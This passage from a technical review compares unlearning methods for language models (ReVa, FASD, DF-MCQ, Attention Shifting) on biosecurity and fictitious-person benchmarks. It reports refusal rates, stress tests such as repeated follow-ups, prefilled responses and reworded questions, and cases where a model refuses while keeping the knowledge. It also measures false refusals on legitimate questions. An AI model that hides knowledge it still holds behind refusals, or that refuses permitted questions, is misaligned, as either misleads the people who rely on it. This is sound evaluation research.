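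$$L_{\text{ReVa}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert h_t - c\,r \rVert^2$$

Because the vector comes from a model under instructions to admit uncertainty, it may partly represent obedience to that instruction.

Gu and colleagues tested Zephyr 7B on about 1,200 open-ended questions made from WMDP's biosecurity set. After a refusal, they asked the model whether it was sure it didn't know, and allowed only "yes" or "no". The table gives the share of all questions that the model refused at first, and the share where it also stood by the refusal.

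| Method | Refused | Refused and stood by it |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.9% | 1.5% |
| RMU | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| RMU, then fine-tuning on refusals | 63.4% | 26.2% |
| RMU, then ReVa | 60.9% | 45.4% |
| BLUR, then ReVa | 64.3% | 63.0% |

Fine-tuning on refusals produced slightly more refusals than applying ReVa after RMU, but more than half of them disappeared after one follow-up. ReVa's refusals lasted better, and its training took about 6 minutes, compared with 211 minutes for refusal fine-tuning without RMU.

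A yes-or-no follow-up is an easy test because the model has no room to give an answer. Gu and colleagues also ran a five-round test with natural, reworded follow-ups. ReVa's refusal rate fell each round, from 64.0% to 51.5%, 41.2%, 31.8% and 25.5%. The model does poorly on multiple-choice versions of these questions, so many of the answers it gave once it stopped refusing were probably made up. When "I don't know" was one of the options, ReVa chose it in only 3% or 7% of cases (two tables disagree), about as rarely as the original model.

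### Forget-Aware Self-Distillation

*Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning* (Chen, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents Forget-Aware Self-Distillation (FASD), a method for multimodal models, which take images as well as text. A typical question shows a face and asks for the person's name or job. FASD trains the model on three objectives at once, using a frozen copy of the original model as the teacher.

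The first objective suppresses the answer. In "The person's name is Jasper Norwood", it applies only to the tokens of the name. If $r_t$ is the ratio of token $t$'s current probability to its original one, and $S$ is the set of answer tokens, the loss is equivalent to

$$L_{\text{span}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\sum_{t \in S}\log\left(1 + r_t^{\beta}\right)$$

This is NPO with a separate ratio for each token, so training continues to suppress the later tokens of a name, as it does with CALIBURN's separate weights.

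To train the refusal, FASD has the model generate eight responses to each forgotten question. The teacher processes the same responses, but with a prompt stating that it has no information about the person and must not guess. Even with this prompt, the teacher tends to follow "Jasper" with "Norwood", so at each position FASD blocks the forgotten answer in the teacher's distribution, rescales the rest as SHRED does, and trains the model towards the resulting distribution. FASD always blocks the first token of the answer, and blocks each later token only when the preceding ones have appeared.

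The third objective trains the model to answer retained questions correctly. The teacher receives the correct answer in its prompt, and the model learns to match the teacher's predictions.

FASD trains the model on its own responses, so it also covers positions in mid-sentence, which JensUn's forget loss does not. But blocking "Lisbon" doesn't by itself favour a refusal. After "Mara Velin was born in", the target may still favour "Porto" over "a place I do not know" if the teacher's prompt doesn't discourage guessing well enough.

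Chen and colleagues tested the method on MLLMU-Bench, a benchmark of fictitious people with photographs. The next table shows the results for Qwen3-VL-8B when they left out parts of FASD. Forced accuracy is the share of correct answers when the model must pick one of four options. GPT-4o mini rated 50 open answers for appropriate refusal on a scale from 0 to 5.

| Version | Forced accuracy | Refusal score | False refusals on retained questions |
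|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 15.8% | 4.42 | 1.2% |
| No answer suppression | 50.0% | 4.10 | 0.5% |
| No refusal training | 58.3% | 1.09 | 0.0% |
| No blocking of the answer | 21.7% | 4.50 | 0.4% |
| No retain objective | 8.3% | 5.00 | 100.0% |

Chen and colleagues credit the answer suppression with removing the knowledge, but without the refusal training, suppression lowered forced accuracy by only 6 points from the original model's 64.2%. The two objectives evidently reinforce each other, so their roles are less separate than the design suggests.

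### Knowledge behind a refusal

A model can refuse to answer a question even when it knows the answer, so it is more useful to measure its accuracy when it can't refuse. The next table gives this accuracy on multiple-choice tests. The benchmarks and models differ, so the figures show how far each method moved its own model towards guessing, but they don't rank the methods.

| Method | Before | After | Guessing |
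|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal fine-tuning with answer preservation | 71.1% | 70.7% | 25% |
| ReVa without RMU | 64.7% | 64.7% | 25% |
| RMU, then ReVa | 64.7% | 30.6% | 25% |
| Steering hidden states towards refusal | 64.2% | 45.8% | 25% |
| FASD | 64.2% | 15.8% | 25% |
| DF-MCQ | 74.3% | 18.9% | 20% |

The first row is the clearest case of concealment, because the model refused 15% of the open questions but had lost almost none of its accuracy. The steering row is a control from Chen and colleagues, in which the model refused 92.5% of questions in one test but still picked many of the correct answers when forced to choose.

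ReVa changes only how the model responds. Without RMU, it did not change accuracy and produced refusals for only 2.4% of questions, so the loss of knowledge in the third row comes from RMU. FASD and DF-MCQ reduce the model's ability to identify the fact. FASD's score is below chance, which could in principle reveal the answer, but an attacker who discards the model's first choice and guesses among the rest would be right only 28% of the time. When Chen and colleagues rotated the order of the options, accuracy was 27.7%.

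Attention Shifting has no comparable result. It makes facts harder to produce in ordinary use, but Tan and colleagues say it suppresses behaviour and may leave traces of the facts inside the model. They expect further training on the forgotten data to bring the facts back.

These tests share a weakness, which is that they score the letters of the options rather than their text. In the public models that Shone and Dunlap examined, unlearning had often suppressed the right letter while the text of the right answer still ranked first. This problem may especially affect DF-MCQ, because it trains on letters. Its yes-or-no test partly addresses the problem, since each question contains the answer's text. When forced to reply, the model output "yes" for 78% of the true statements and for between 58% and 75% of the false ones, depending on the set, which is at most a modest difference. None of the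 four methods has been tested with relearning or a trained decoder, and the earlier layer-based evidence suggests that at least RMU would do badly on both.

### Reworded questions

Attention Shifting still worked fairly well when Tan and colleagues reworded the questions or added noise. The forgotten tokens stayed out of the 50 most likely predictions at least 92% of the time. Hallucinations returned in 5% to 7% of answers, so the perfect score applies only to the original wording.

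The evidence conflicts on whether a model unlearned with FASD still refuses when the questions change. After unlearning, Qwen3-VL-8B chose the correct option for only 3.9% of the questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had reworded. On MLLMU-Bench's own test set, which has both reworded questions and altered photographs of the forgotten people, accuracy was 40.0%, down from 60.8% before unlearning. In open responses on this set, word overlap with the correct answers fell only from 0.354 to 0.329, compared with a drop from 0.613 to 0.080 on the original questions. Refusals should have an overlap near zero, so the model seems to have answered many of these questions instead of refusing. The altered photographs are a likely cause, since the GPT-5.6 Sol test changed only the wording.

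Chen and colleagues also tried starting the model's response for it, and accuracy was 1.7%. In the main text they describe this opening as containing the answer, but the openings in their appendix are neutral, such as "The correct answer is:". If the appendix is right, the harder case, in which the user supplies the first part of the name, remains untested.

### Refusals in the wrong place

With FASD, the model refused every retained question when trained without the retain objective, and 1.2% of them when trained with it. But those questions concern people who were also in the training data. The same is true of JensUn's retained questions, where refusals reached 9% on the closest subjects. On questions about real celebrities, whom FASD didn't train on, accuracy fell from 80.6% to 78.2%.

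DF-MCQ did more damage to performance on related questions. Sun and colleagues asked about things mentioned in the Wikipedia articles on the people to be forgotten, such as Rantzau, the birthplace of the historian Wilhelm Wattenbach. Accuracy on multiple-choice versions of these questions fell from 76.7% to 63.2%. In open-ended answers, overlap with the correct answers stayed about the same, and the model still gave Rantzau's location correctly. The method therefore seems to disrupt multiple-choice answering more than it spreads refusals to related topics.

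After ReVa, accuracy on MMLU was 57.6%, compared with 58.5% for the original model, and the number of correct answers on a general quiz didn't change. These broad averages could hide a rise in refusals about harmless biology.

### A refusal as a sign of removal

None of the four studies tested whether an outsider could tell from a refusal that someone's data had been removed. The closest evidence is forget quality on TOFU, where Attention Shifting scored 0.17 and ULD scored 0.89. Attention Shifting's lower score means it is further from the retrained model, though still above the usual threshold of 0.05. Forget quality is based on the probabilities of right and wrong answers, not on refusals. Tan and colleagues reject the comparison with a retrained model because they think silence or a refusal is better than copying that model's made-up answers.

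Reducing false refusals makes this problem worse, because a refusal becomes stronger evidence that someone's data was removed. Suppose a model refuses 93% of questions about people whose data was removed and 1% of questions about everyone else. A refusal is then 93 times as likely for a removed person as for anyone else. If the model also refuses 80% of questions about people it never learned about, a refusal about someone obscure is only about 1.2 times as likely after removal as without it. Training the model to say when it doesn't know something would therefore make Mara Velin's removal harder to detect, but not a president's, because everyone expects the model to know about a president.
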